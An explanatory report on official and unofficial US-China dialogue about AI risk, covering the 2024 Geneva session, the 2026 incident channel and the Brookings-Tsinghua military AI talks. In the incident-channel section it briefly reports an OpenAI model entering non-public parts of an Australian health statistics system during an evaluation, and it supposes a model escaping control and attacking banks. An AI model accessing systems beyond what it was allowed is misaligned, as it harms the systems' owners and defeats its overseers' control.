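# Industry, multilateral and third-country channels for US-China dialogue on AI

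## Official US-China talks on AI and the channels around them

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, but their governments have rarely talked to each other about its dangers. Officials held one session on the subject in Geneva in May 2024 and did not take it up again until September 2026, in New York. Within a week of the New York talks, the two presidents had agreed on a standing dialogue and a direct line for reporting serious AI incidents. Between the Geneva and New York talks, scientists, company staff, former officials and think-tank researchers from both countries kept meeting. Some of them believe their meetings helped make the official talks possible, though the evidence for this is weaker than their belief suggests.

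### Tracks, places and platforms

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are official talks between governments, and the Geneva session is the standard example for AI. Track 2 talks are unofficial talks between experts, former officials or company staff, who do not speak for their governments. Scott Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington, convenes such talks between American and Chinese AI experts, according to the author's note in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026). A convenor invites the participants, sets the agenda and often pays for the talks.

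In Track 1.5 dialogues, private experts meet serving officials, who usually attend in a personal capacity. The Asia Society, a New York non-profit, runs one with a Chinese partner. It began in 2023, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). The third round took place in Beijing on 25 August 2026. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026) that about 40 people took part and that AI came up alongside trade, healthcare, food security and cultural exchange.

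The Chinese co-host of the Beijing event was the International Department of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Its head gave the keynote speech, and staff of government departments and local governments attended. Xinhua's list of American participants included figures from the strategic and business communities, such as John L. Thornton, co-chair of the Asia Society's trustees, but no serving officials. Americans could therefore present ideas directly to the Chinese party-state, while ideas from Chinese participants still had to be passed on to Washington.

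Two further terms describe where people meet. A third-country meeting brings Americans and Chinese together in another country or at that country's invitation. A meeting can be both Track 1 and third-country, as the 2024 Geneva meeting was. A multilateral platform is a body or conference of many states that includes both countries, such as the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose November 2026 summit in Shenzhen gave Donald Trump and Xi Jinping an occasion to meet.

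### Geneva, May 2024

Official US-China talks on AI originated in a November 2023 meeting between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping at Woodside, near San Francisco, where the two leaders decided that their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. Xi was in California for an APEC summit, his last trip to the United States before 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026).

Six months later the delegations met in Geneva. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing on the institutions behind the talks, reports that the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security and the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology led for the United States, and that the Foreign Ministry department that handles North America and Oceania led for China. Neither the ministry's arms control department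 nor US arms control officials took part.

The session produced no meaningful progress, and the usual explanation is that the two sides came to discuss different things. According to Singer, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in some detail, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy specialists who wanted Washington to lift its controls on exports of advanced chips to China. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, an essay by a participant in unofficial talks, gives a similar account and adds that the Americans' focus on AI misuse, explicitly including misuse by China, was another source of friction. People familiar with the meeting said the Americans complained privately that the Chinese delegation leaned towards diplomats and generalists and did not engage with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of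 the day.

These accounts agree that the two sides' agendas were mismatched but disagree about the American delegation's technical expertise. Asia Society's analysts fault both governments for a sore lack of such expertise in Geneva, whereas Singer credits the American side with bringing it. Both could be right, since diplomats can lead a delegation that includes engineers. The complaints also come mostly from Americans. Chinese officials who went to Geneva to protest against chip restrictions, and did so, may have considered the meeting worthwhile.

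A few months later, the United States convened a network of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department post behind it continued after Trump returned to office. Asia Society attributes this mainly to staffing: generalists had run the channel, and no institution with technical capacity and authority over frontier models had a stake in keeping it going. That may be right, but the new administration's lack of enthusiasm for the idea would also have been enough to end the channel, and one case is too little evidence to separate the two causes.

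### From the freeze to Shenzhen

For most of the next two years, the two governments argued about chips and computing power. Chinese calls to resume talks came from people close to the government but outside it. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving the Track 1 dialogue. At the Munich Security Conference in February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of a newsletter on AI safety in China, reports both statements.

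Washington gave its first public sign of movement on 24 April, when a Treasury official told reporters that AI would be on the agenda of the coming summit. In early May the Wall Street Journal reported that the two sides were considering recurring talks on models that behave unexpectedly, autonomous military systems and attacks by non-state groups using open-source tools. When a reporter asked who would lead for Beijing, China's Foreign Ministry had no information to give.

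After Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Washington issued no parallel statement, which Asia Society's analysts took as an early sign of how unready the American side was. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, however, ranked talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important results. He said the talks were meant to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and he expected them to begin within four to eight weeks.

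They did not. Ten weeks later, on 21 July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that officials now planned to meet in September, before Xi's visit to the United States. It would be the first such exchange under Trump.

That exchange took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, during a round of trade talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team, and Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, represented the United States. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is the Chinese readout, the public summary that a side issues after a meeting. It mentions AI only in its headline and its last sentence, which reports that the teams also discussed the subject. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national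 security threats, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

Xi's state visit to Washington followed from 23 to 25 September. On the Friday, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the presidents had finished without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), that listed a new dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents among the results. Beijing confirmed both on Saturday.

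The two governments gave the dialogue different names, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a report on the trade site ChinaTechNews. The American text called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, while the Chinese text called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese State Council still wrote "AI" the next day. The American text also placed the next exchange "by" November, and the Chinese text "in" November. Both governments wrote of a "next" exchange, so they presumably counted New York as the first.

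The texts match in substance. The only commitments in them are the incident channel and an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Within days, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, stated the American limit, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

In October the two sides were discussing whether the next summit could produce cooperation on AI, according to unnamed sources cited in The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Relations were strained in the weeks before the summit. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. The chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of those chips, also resigned in a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy.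 Trump and Xi still met for an hour on 19 November, on the margins of APEC in Shenzhen, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described the mood as warm. Trump warned that AI regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of the technology, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). However, they reached an understanding that humans should take part in major military decisions.

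It is unclear whether the dialogue itself met in November. On 17 November, the day before APEC, the governments had not announced a date for it. Bessent listed the trip's results on American television on 20 November and did not mention a session, judging by the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Brookings held an online discussion three days later on how the two countries were moving forward with the dialogue and the channel, and its notice, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), does not mention a session either. Officials may have met privately, or the two governments may regard the leaders' hour of talks in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. As of early December there is no public sign of a separate working meeting, which is weak evidence that none took place.

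Trump and Xi's next scheduled meeting, which they expect to be their fourth of the year, is at the summit of the Group of 20 large economies in Miami in mid-December. Their pending business is mostly trade: cuts in import duties on some $30 billion of goods, and a tariff truce that expires on 10 January 2027. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. In July, Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, reported from unnamed sources that Washington had hollowed out the group's agenda and saw the summit chiefly as a setting for the two leaders to meet. If AI comes up in Miami, it will probably be in talks between Trump and Xi.

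### What the incident channel still lacks

The United States and China have agreed to have an AI incident channel but have not yet set it up. News coverage has compared it to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Bessent has said that either government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements do not specify who would staff the line, what counts as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert.

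Staffing is difficult because a useful alert needs somebody who can judge what a model has done and somebody who can order a response. In both countries these are different people, a problem Asia Society calls the expertise-authority gap. Within the US government, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the best knowledge of frontier models. This Commerce Department unit tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others under voluntary arrangements, but it cannot license a model or stop its release. In June 2026 officials reportedly told it to pause publication of its evaluations. Bessent has influence with the president, but his staff is small and the Treasury has little experience with AI. The National Security Agency has both expertise and influence, but as an intelligence service it is an awkward partner for Beijing.

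China's difficulty is different. Foreigners tend to treat the China AI Safety and Development Association as the counterpart of the American centre, but it is a network of existing institutes and does not test models itself, although several of its members do. The Foreign Ministry can speak for China abroad but cannot direct the planning, security and military bodies that would have to act on an alert. If a hotline connected to the ministry, its staff would need to ask others what a message meant.

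The only hint of a threshold for using the line is the American proposal in New York, which covered incidents that count as national security threats. The September agreement does not include that criterion. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted on the day that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the line and what notice each side would owe the other. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics system during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that anyone's individual records had been accessed. It is arguable whether Washington should tell Beijing about an event like this, in which a frontier model crossed a boundary on its own, in a third country, with no known damage, and the two governments have published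 nothing that would settle the question.

Who writes the definition is also a political matter. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai supports mutual exchange on safety incidents but has warned that China would not accept a framework designed solely by the United States.

What each side must do after an alert matters most in a crisis. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria and a common idea of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing had raised the same danger in May. A warning that the sender's model has escaped its control and is attacking the recipient's banks helps only if the recipient believes it and knows what the sender will do next. Bessent also wants the dialogue to cover pre-release checks on advanced models and human authority over consequential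 decisions, neither of which appears in the Chinese summary.

### Why the talks resumed in 2026

One explanation is that Anthropic's model Mythos alarmed Washington. In the spring of 2026, the model proved so good at finding security holes in software that the company gave access only to a few partners and vetted researchers. It could apparently also turn those holes into working attacks quickly. Geopolitechs compares the effect with earlier shocks that moved governments, such as the Cuban missile crisis and Chernobyl, and explains why an alarmed Washington would turn to Beijing. If American officials hold back a dangerous model while Chinese firms release an equally capable one, criminals and terrorists will use the Chinese one. Chinese models were not far behind. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation reportedly put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier, and the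 research group Epoch AI estimated an average lag of about seven months.

The timing of the talks is consistent with the idea that alarm over Mythos prompted them. So is the aim Bessent gave, which was to keep such models from non-state actors. He had also been warning American banks about AI-driven attacks, and a Chinese foreign-policy institute with close ties to the state cited Mythos in an essay on the eve of the Beijing summit. The pace fits this explanation less well, because a four-to-eight-week deadline slipped to September, and governments that are truly alarmed do not usually allow such a delay.

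The trade agenda explains the pace of the talks and much about their form. Trump had put Bessent in charge of the trade negotiations, and the AI dialogue grew out of those, according to Asia Society's analysts. That is why the Treasury secretary led for the United States, why his counterpart in New York was a vice-premier responsible for trade negotiations, and why AI appeared in the last sentence of a trade readout. But it does not explain why AI was on a trade agenda at all. The two explanations work best together, with Mythos giving the governments a reason to discuss AI at trade talks that already included the right officials.

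Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after China signed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July, according to a summary Asia Times (2026) published before the September summit. The partnerships cannot explain why the dialogue restarted, because the two presidents had agreed to it two months before the conference. At most, they might help explain why the US was eager to talk in September.

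Some evidence suggests that unofficial talks laid the groundwork. On 12 May, four months before the presidents agreed to build one, Xiao Qian proposed "communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents", among other narrow steps. Two days later Cai Cuihong listed incident reporting, crisis communication and early warning. American experts had been pressing for incident reporting and cross-border information sharing in Track 2 meetings, according to a first-hand account in Geopolitechs. The idea was therefore already circulating among people who knew each other's arguments well.

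On present evidence, it is a guess that this unofficial groundwork caused the restart of official talks. The timing is again a problem, because Xiao and Cai published in the week of the summit, nearly three weeks after the Treasury had announced that AI would be on the agenda. They may have shaped official thinking, or they may have been writing to a brief the governments had already set. Hotlines are also an old idea, and officials could have thought of one for AI without attending a seminar. In Asia Society's judgement, US officials had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety experts up to then, and there is no public evidence that a proposal passed from an unofficial meeting to Bessent. The groundwork may still have given both sides a shared vocabulary when they needed one.

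### How much unofficial contact there was

A firm number would help to judge that guess, but it is hard to find. Geopolitechs reports that exchanges among think tanks, experts and companies "remained relatively active" while official dialogue stalled, but gives no count. A partial list includes the Asia Society's Track 1.5 dialogue, which had reached its third round by August 2026, and the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of scientists' meetings that issued statements from Ditchley Park in England in 2023 and from Beijing and Venice in 2024. It also includes Singer's talks and any Track 2 programmes on technology at bodies such as the National Committee on United States-China Relations, whose page *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026) lists Track 2 dialogues among its regular work.

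This gives a minimum of about half a dozen known meetings between China and the West, but no maximum. Any total would vary severalfold depending on whether one counts series or single meetings, dialogues on AI alone or every dialogue with an hour on AI, and only US-China groups or wider ones. Convenors often keep meetings private, so a rising count may only mean that more of them have started to publicize theirs. Even a large number of meetings would not show that anyone in government took notice.

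### Four questions

Contact and influence are easy to confuse, so it helps to ask four separate questions about each channel. The first is whether people kept meeting while relations between the governments were bad. This is the easiest to answer, because the dates of meetings can be compared with those of sanctions, boycotts and cancelled talks. The second is whether their discussions reached officials, which guest lists, briefings and borrowed phrases in government documents can show. In the Beijing round of August 2026, the discussions reached Chinese officials by design because the Party co-hosted, though officials who hear an idea may not act on it.

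One test of unofficial expert dialogue is whether official talks resumed sooner than they would have without it. This can't be observed directly, so the best available method is to compare the dialogue with fields where unofficial contact stopped, and with other events that could have brought officials back. A second test is whether the dialogue contributed to an agreement. To trace an agreement to the dialogue, researchers need a proposal that predates official interest in it and is specific enough that two people would not think of it independently. They also need a known route from the meeting to the people who negotiated the text.

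Participants are often the only witnesses to a dialogue, so their testimony is indispensable for establishing that contact took place, but it is weaker evidence of influence. They know what was said in the room but seldom know what an official did with the memo afterwards, or how many other memos the official had on the same subject. They also have reasons to believe the dialogue mattered, since convenors have to raise money for the next round and experts like to think that they were heard. This applies even to the best sources on AI. Singer argues for official talks and runs unofficial ones; the Asia Society publishes analysis of the dialogue and co-hosts a channel beside it; the Geopolitechs author enjoys the meetings and says so. These interests do not make them wrong, but a participant's confidence is not enough to confirm a claim of influence. Officials' silence does not refute one either,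 because they have their own reasons to keep quiet about where an idea came from, especially if it came from a meeting with the other side.

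## Expert talks on military AI since 2019

The best-known unofficial US-China dialogue on AI concerns its military use. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing started it in October 2019, more than four years before the first official session in Geneva, and still run it. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who has taken part in such talks, makes one of the boldest claims of influence in the field. He says that quiet work among experts made possible the 2024 pledge by Biden and Xi to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

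### How the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue works

The idea of a US-China dialogue on AI and national security came up in July 2019, when the Tsinghua centre held a session on AI at its World Peace Forum. Brookings approached the centre's chair, a former vice foreign minister, about it, and the first round followed in October. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, gave this account at a public event transcribed in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025).

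Chris Meserole helped launch the dialogue at Brookings and now heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies. He said at the same event that he had feared an arms race. AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, had convinced many people that AI was advancing fast. Each country was likely to invest in military AI because the other did, and without contact they might slide into a conflict neither wanted. Meserole's group began with two countries because they believed norms against the spread of nuclear weapons had started between two powers and later reached other states.

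Colin Kahl, an under secretary of defence in the Biden administration, had led the American team for about two years by January 2025. The Chinese team draws on a pool of more than 20 experts, not all of whom attend every round. Neither government funds the talks. Kahl and his colleague Ryan Hass name the funders in *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, an April 2024 Brookings essay, as the Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank, and the Minderoo Foundation, founded by the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest.

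The teams held early conversations in Beijing, met online during the pandemic, and have otherwise met in third countries. The ninth round took place in Munich on 18 February 2024. By January 2025 the teams had held eleven rounds and were planning to meet again alongside the next Munich Security Conference.

At first each side wrote memos for the other before a round. Meserole thought the most useful were those on how AI systems fail. If American planners believe that the Chinese do not understand these failures and will field unsafe weapons, they have a reason to hurry and cut corners themselves, and the same goes for Chinese planners. A memo showing that the other side understands the problem weakens that reason, but only if the people who buy weapons hear about the memo. Meserole believes the exercise helped to answer those who wanted to rush, but gave no example of a programme that slowed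 down.

The talks then moved on to scenarios. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs wargames at Stanford's Hoover Institution, began with short hypotheticals, such as an AI-enabled conventional weapon going off by accident. She hoped these would stop people from reciting prepared positions. She recalled that even the first attempt touched on nuclear use and that the participants were willing to discuss it. Later the two teams took turns writing the scenarios. When they met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same side and tried to stop a war from escalating after an AI system made a mistake.

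Schneider wrote her scenarios so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. That let the players treat the accident as a danger to both countries, but it also removed the question of whom to blame, which would matter most in a real crisis. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity specialist who took part, recalled that almost everyone ended up stressing the need for a human in the loop, meaning a person who must decide before the system acts. The two teams proposed different scenarios, so each could see what the other feared.

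### What the experts agreed on

In their April 2024 essay, Hass and Kahl listed several shared understandings. One was that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, in particular the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. Another was that such weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control. A third was that humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

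The most tangible product is a glossary. The teams were unsure what the other side meant by basic terms, so they set up a working group on terminology, which Dong Ting, a fellow at the Tsinghua centre, joined in 2023. The glossary's first six entries included lethality, autonomous weapons systems and human-machine interaction. For each term, the group compared the definitions that American and Chinese agencies had published, rather than writing a common one. Brookings and Tsinghua published the glossary in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026.

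The glossary is less than an agreement, but a negotiator who had it would notice if the two governments were signing a sentence about "autonomous" weapons and meant different machines by it. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by the researcher Yaqi Li, goes further and calls the glossary more precise than anything the US government has produced on AI terminology. That is hard to reconcile with how the glossary was compiled, since the American half of the early entries came from the US government. Li argues more convincingly that there is no mechanism for passing the definitions to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency that would have to adopt them.

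### How the dialogue kept going

Participants and outside writers agree that the dialogue began under the first Trump administration, in a period of low trust, and continued through the pandemic and the August 2022 Taiwan crisis, when Beijing cut off several official channels. The dates of most rounds are harder to find. The known totals give an average of one round every six or seven months up to February 2024, but there could have been a long gap between some rounds.

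In 2026 Li still gave the total as twelve rounds, only one more than Kahl had given in January 2025. Either the rounds had become less frequent or Li's count was out of date. The teams were still in touch in the summer of 2026, when Xiao shared a stage with R. David Edelman, a former US official in the Brookings group, at a United Nations conference on AI and security in Geneva.

Xiao attributes the dialogue's survival mostly to both teams' conviction that the subject was too important to drop and that scholars should prepare while governments were not ready to talk. They also had a precedent. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including the United States and China, had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussion.

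Meserole's reasons are more practical. For the first few years the group published nothing about its meetings, so nobody had to defend at home what they had said. Participants had also met over dinner before the pandemic moved the meetings online. According to Dong, when substantive discussion became hard, the teams could continue working on terminology. They could compare what each meant by "meaningful human control" without agreeing on how much of it a weapon needed.

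Foundation funding probably also helped the talks continue. A ministry that pays for a dialogue can cancel it to send a message, and neither ministry had that option here. Even so, Xiao said that the talks became harder as sanctions accumulated, and that tension between the two countries had limited what the group achieved.

### Thailand and Geneva in May 2024

A parallel series of unofficial talks held a meeting in Thailand in May 2024, within about a week of the official session in Geneva. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes the meeting, based on interviews with Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and another former senior American official who asked not to be named. The participants in the series had begun discussing AI around 2018, and by about 2020 they were working on shared definitions and a voluntary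 code of conduct for autonomous weapons.

In one of their exercises, set between the fictional countries Green-Land and Blue-Land, one country's weapon hits the other's aircraft and kills the pilot. The weapon's owner says that an algorithm failed and nobody ordered the attack. The participants soon realized that no one would believe this if the two countries were as hostile as the United States and China. A principle such as "AI weapons must be safe" is then useless, because the owner needs evidence, prepared before the accident, of how it tested the weapon.

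So the group moved on to testing standards and what should happen after an accident. The experts discussed what would count as an incident (perhaps a death, or the loss of equipment as small as a tank) and how to keep the weapon out of service until it was fixed. They also discussed how an investigation could find the cause in a way the other side would trust, since neither country is likely to let the other's investigators examine its equipment. The governments' planned AI incident channel will face the same problem of getting each side to trust what the other reports.

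On this evidence, the talks in Thailand went much deeper than those in Geneva. The governments held one session in Geneva, with mismatched agendas and no working text. Hass later called it "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). The experts had met for years, and the Americans among them hoped to complete proposed standards in Thailand.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the officials in Geneva. The experts could go into detail because nothing they wrote would bind an army, while the officials had to consider the consequences of each sentence. DefenseScoop also conducted its interviews before the meeting, so they record what the Americans planned to do there. Even in private, the expert talks had difficult moments. The unnamed former official remembered a discussion of acceptable error rates in which a Chinese official, possibly joking, suggested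 75 per cent safety and asked whether that meant one dead American. If the Chinese official was in office at the time, that session was closer to Track 1.5 than to Track 2.

The discussions reached officials in Washington. The American team met Pentagon staff from the policy and emerging-technology offices before leaving for Thailand and arranged to see them again afterwards. The Americans could only hope that something similar happened on the Chinese side. One participant told DefenseScoop that, without Track 2, AI would probably not have been among the seven results of the presidents' 2023 summit at Woodside, because officials must feel comfortable with such a complicated subject before they recommend it to a leader. That is plausible, but the presidents would probably have discussed AI anyway, since they met near San Francisco in November 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release.

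### Testing the Lima claim

On 16 November 2024, at their last meeting as presidents, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They met during the APEC summit in Lima. Shanahan told the American broadcaster NPR in *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that the agreement was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue" at the Track 2 level.

Others close to the talks have made stronger or weaker claims about their influence. Kahl said in January 2025 that the aim had been to find an area of agreement among the experts and that "we're proud to say" the presidents had endorsed it, but he did not say that the experts' agreement led to the endorsement. Forrest, whose foundation helps fund the dialogue, said that the progress on nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary". This is the least likely account, because a glossary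 does not commit anyone to a rule.

The order of events is as follows.

| Date | Unofficial experts | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | First Brookings-Tsinghua round | |
| October 2022 | | Washington states the rule for its own nuclear forces |
| November 2023 | | Biden and Xi agree to hold official talks on AI |
| April 2024 | Hass and Kahl publish the experts' common position | |
| May 2024 | Thailand meeting | A US official asks China and Russia to match the American rule; Geneva session |
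| August 2024 | Brookings and Tsinghua publish the glossary | |
| November 2024 | | Biden and Xi affirm the principle in Lima |

The experts published their position seven months before Lima, and it is close to the pledge in substance, which counts in Shanahan's favour. They had also been discussing AI and nuclear use in their scenarios for some time. But American officials did not need the experts to give them the idea. The Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 had already committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for any decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. In early May 2024, a State Department official publicly invited China and Russia to make a similar statement.

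The experts could have influenced Beijing's decision to agree, because Chinese participants had spent years discussing the question with Americans and could tell their own government that the proposal was not a trap. Shanahan probably has this in mind. No public account from the Chinese side describes such advice, though, and there are simpler explanations. The pledge barely constrains China unless it intends to let a machine launch its missiles. It contains no inspections or deadline, and it gave both leaders a result to announce at their last meeting. The principle is also so simple that two governments could easily arrive at it separately.

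Shanahan, Kahl and Forrest were all outside government when the presidents met, and none has described how the text was negotiated. The dates support, at most, the claim that Track 2 made it easier for China to accept an American request, so "only possible" is too strong.

### Military contacts after 2022

Sarah Beran gives a better account of how governments use Track 2 dialogues to pass on ideas, because she did so as a US official. Beijing cut off direct talks between the two armed forces after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Beran was the top China official on the National Security Council at the time. She told NPR that the Americans used Track 2 dialogues to float ideas about how the talks might resume, at what level and on which topics, then took the results back into formal channels and negotiated there. Biden and Xi agreed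 at Woodside in November 2023 to restore the talks.

The Lima claim lacks this kind of testimony. Beran describes her own actions, and the ideas were about specific matters that negotiators later had to settle. The ideas also moved in the opposite direction from the one that experts usually describe. They started in the White House, and the experts' meetings were a place to try them out, where a Chinese refusal would embarrass nobody.

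She was about to become president of the National Committee on United States-China Relations, which runs Track 2 dialogues, so she had an interest in their reputation. She does not say how the Chinese side received the ideas, or claim that the talks would have resumed any later without them. Military contact still stayed cut for well over a year. Formal diplomatic channels remained open, since the Americans went back to them to negotiate, and a summit with Xi gave both governments a reason to have something ready. Track 2 may have saved the negotiators some time in settling the format and topics, but the decision to resume was up to the leaders.

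### Does Track 2 achieve anything?

Hass has met scepticism about such dialogues both in government and since leaving it. One complaint is that people without authority talk at length and nothing follows. At the January 2025 event, for example, a journalist asked how the two countries' approaches to military AI differed, and at first nobody answered. Schneider then said that no one on the panel could speak for either side's military.

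Edelman, in the Brookings conversation with Hass, accepts that the experts have no authority and argues that this is useful, because they explore ideas rather than policies and a government can deny any connection with the results. He says officials depend on outsiders because they have no time for a hundred hours of discussion or a fifty-page study of each question. This is a reasonable defence, but if governments can deny every link to a dialogue, it will be hard to prove whether it succeeded or failed.

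Hass answers that progress is "very jagged", with several meetings that seem to achieve nothing and then one that achieves a lot. That may well be true of long negotiations, but the same argument can excuse any number of empty meetings, so it needs some outside sign of progress to be convincing. The glossary is one such sign, and Beran's account is another.

Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank that runs its own dialogues, makes a more modest case for the talks. They give each side what he calls a road map of the other's views and likely reactions. He told NPR that they can gain time and prepare for official contact, but that they need some support from both governments and cannot make up for a lack of leadership. This is the defence that best fits the record. The experts' work on military contacts was useful because the White House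 at the time wanted to restore those contacts.

According to Li's essay, a further obstacle in Washington is that the Americans who attend dialogues with the Chinese and those who brief Congress on AI strategy mostly belong to separate professional circles with different funders. The separation is not complete, since the Pentagon briefings around the Thailand meeting depended on former officials who, as one told DefenseScoop, could "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues. Such contacts presumably lose much of their value when a new administration replaces those colleagues, as happened in January 2025.

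A different doubt about the Chinese participants is that they work at institutions close to the state, and Western researchers cannot always tell whether a position is the speaker's own. At the January 2025 event, Lu said that current methods would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AI that equals or exceeds human thinking in all areas), while Xiao noted that some Chinese scientists strongly believe they will. Such disagreement in front of foreigners suggests that they were not reciting a script. But no Chinese panellist took up the question on military approaches, and Schneider remarked that Washington had published its policies on military AI while the Americans were still waiting for comparable public statements from China. Chinese participants may be freest to disagree on subjects where Beijing has not taken a position.

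Some of the Americans see the Chinese participants' closeness to the state as an advantage. The unnamed official in DefenseScoop's report assumes that someone at every meeting is collecting information and does not mind, because a report through Chinese intelligence will reach the leadership faster. This helps Americans convey their views but is less useful for learning what Chinese officers think.

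The Chinese participants have also addressed the charge that Track 2 is "merely talking". Xiao, Lu and two others discussed it in a May 2026 podcast, Tsinghua CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), whose introduction suggests that keeping channels open may itself reduce risk. Xiao had earlier set a similarly low standard for success. She said in 2025 that the original purpose was to build understanding and avoid misreading each other, and that by this measure the dialogue had succeeded among the experts themselves. She did not claim that this understanding extends to the people who would command AI-enabled weapons.

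### The November 2026 understanding

The Lima pledge covered only nuclear weapons, but two years later the US and Chinese presidents appeared to go further. On 20 November 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI generally, and he counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip.

Bessent's wording, as AsiaOne reported it, leaves unclear which decisions would require a human. He said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that the technology makes, which would cover a single drone choosing a target. But in the same sentence he said it should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and he later said that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. Under these two narrower versions, a commander could approve an attack and leave every later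 choice to machines. Bessent did not define "major" or "involved".

Chinese statements differ from this account but do not contradict it. In the official English readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The readout does not mention military decisions or present Xi's statement as something Trump agreed to. Xi had already used the phrase when he met Trump in Washington in September, according to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), so it is not a sign of a new agreement in Shenzhen.

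*习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), the longer Chinese-language readout from Xinhua, also does not mention military AI. The only concrete item in its paragraph on what both sides agreed is an action plan for "constructive strategic stability" between the two countries. Trump's remarks are in a separate paragraph, where he names super intelligence, farm goods and energy as areas for more cooperation.

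The two men may have exchanged a few sentences on the subject, which Bessent then described as an agreement. Or Beijing may have accepted the principle privately but preferred not to publish a limit on its armed forces. The readouts don't show which happened, and until a Chinese official confirms the understanding, it rests on Bessent's account.

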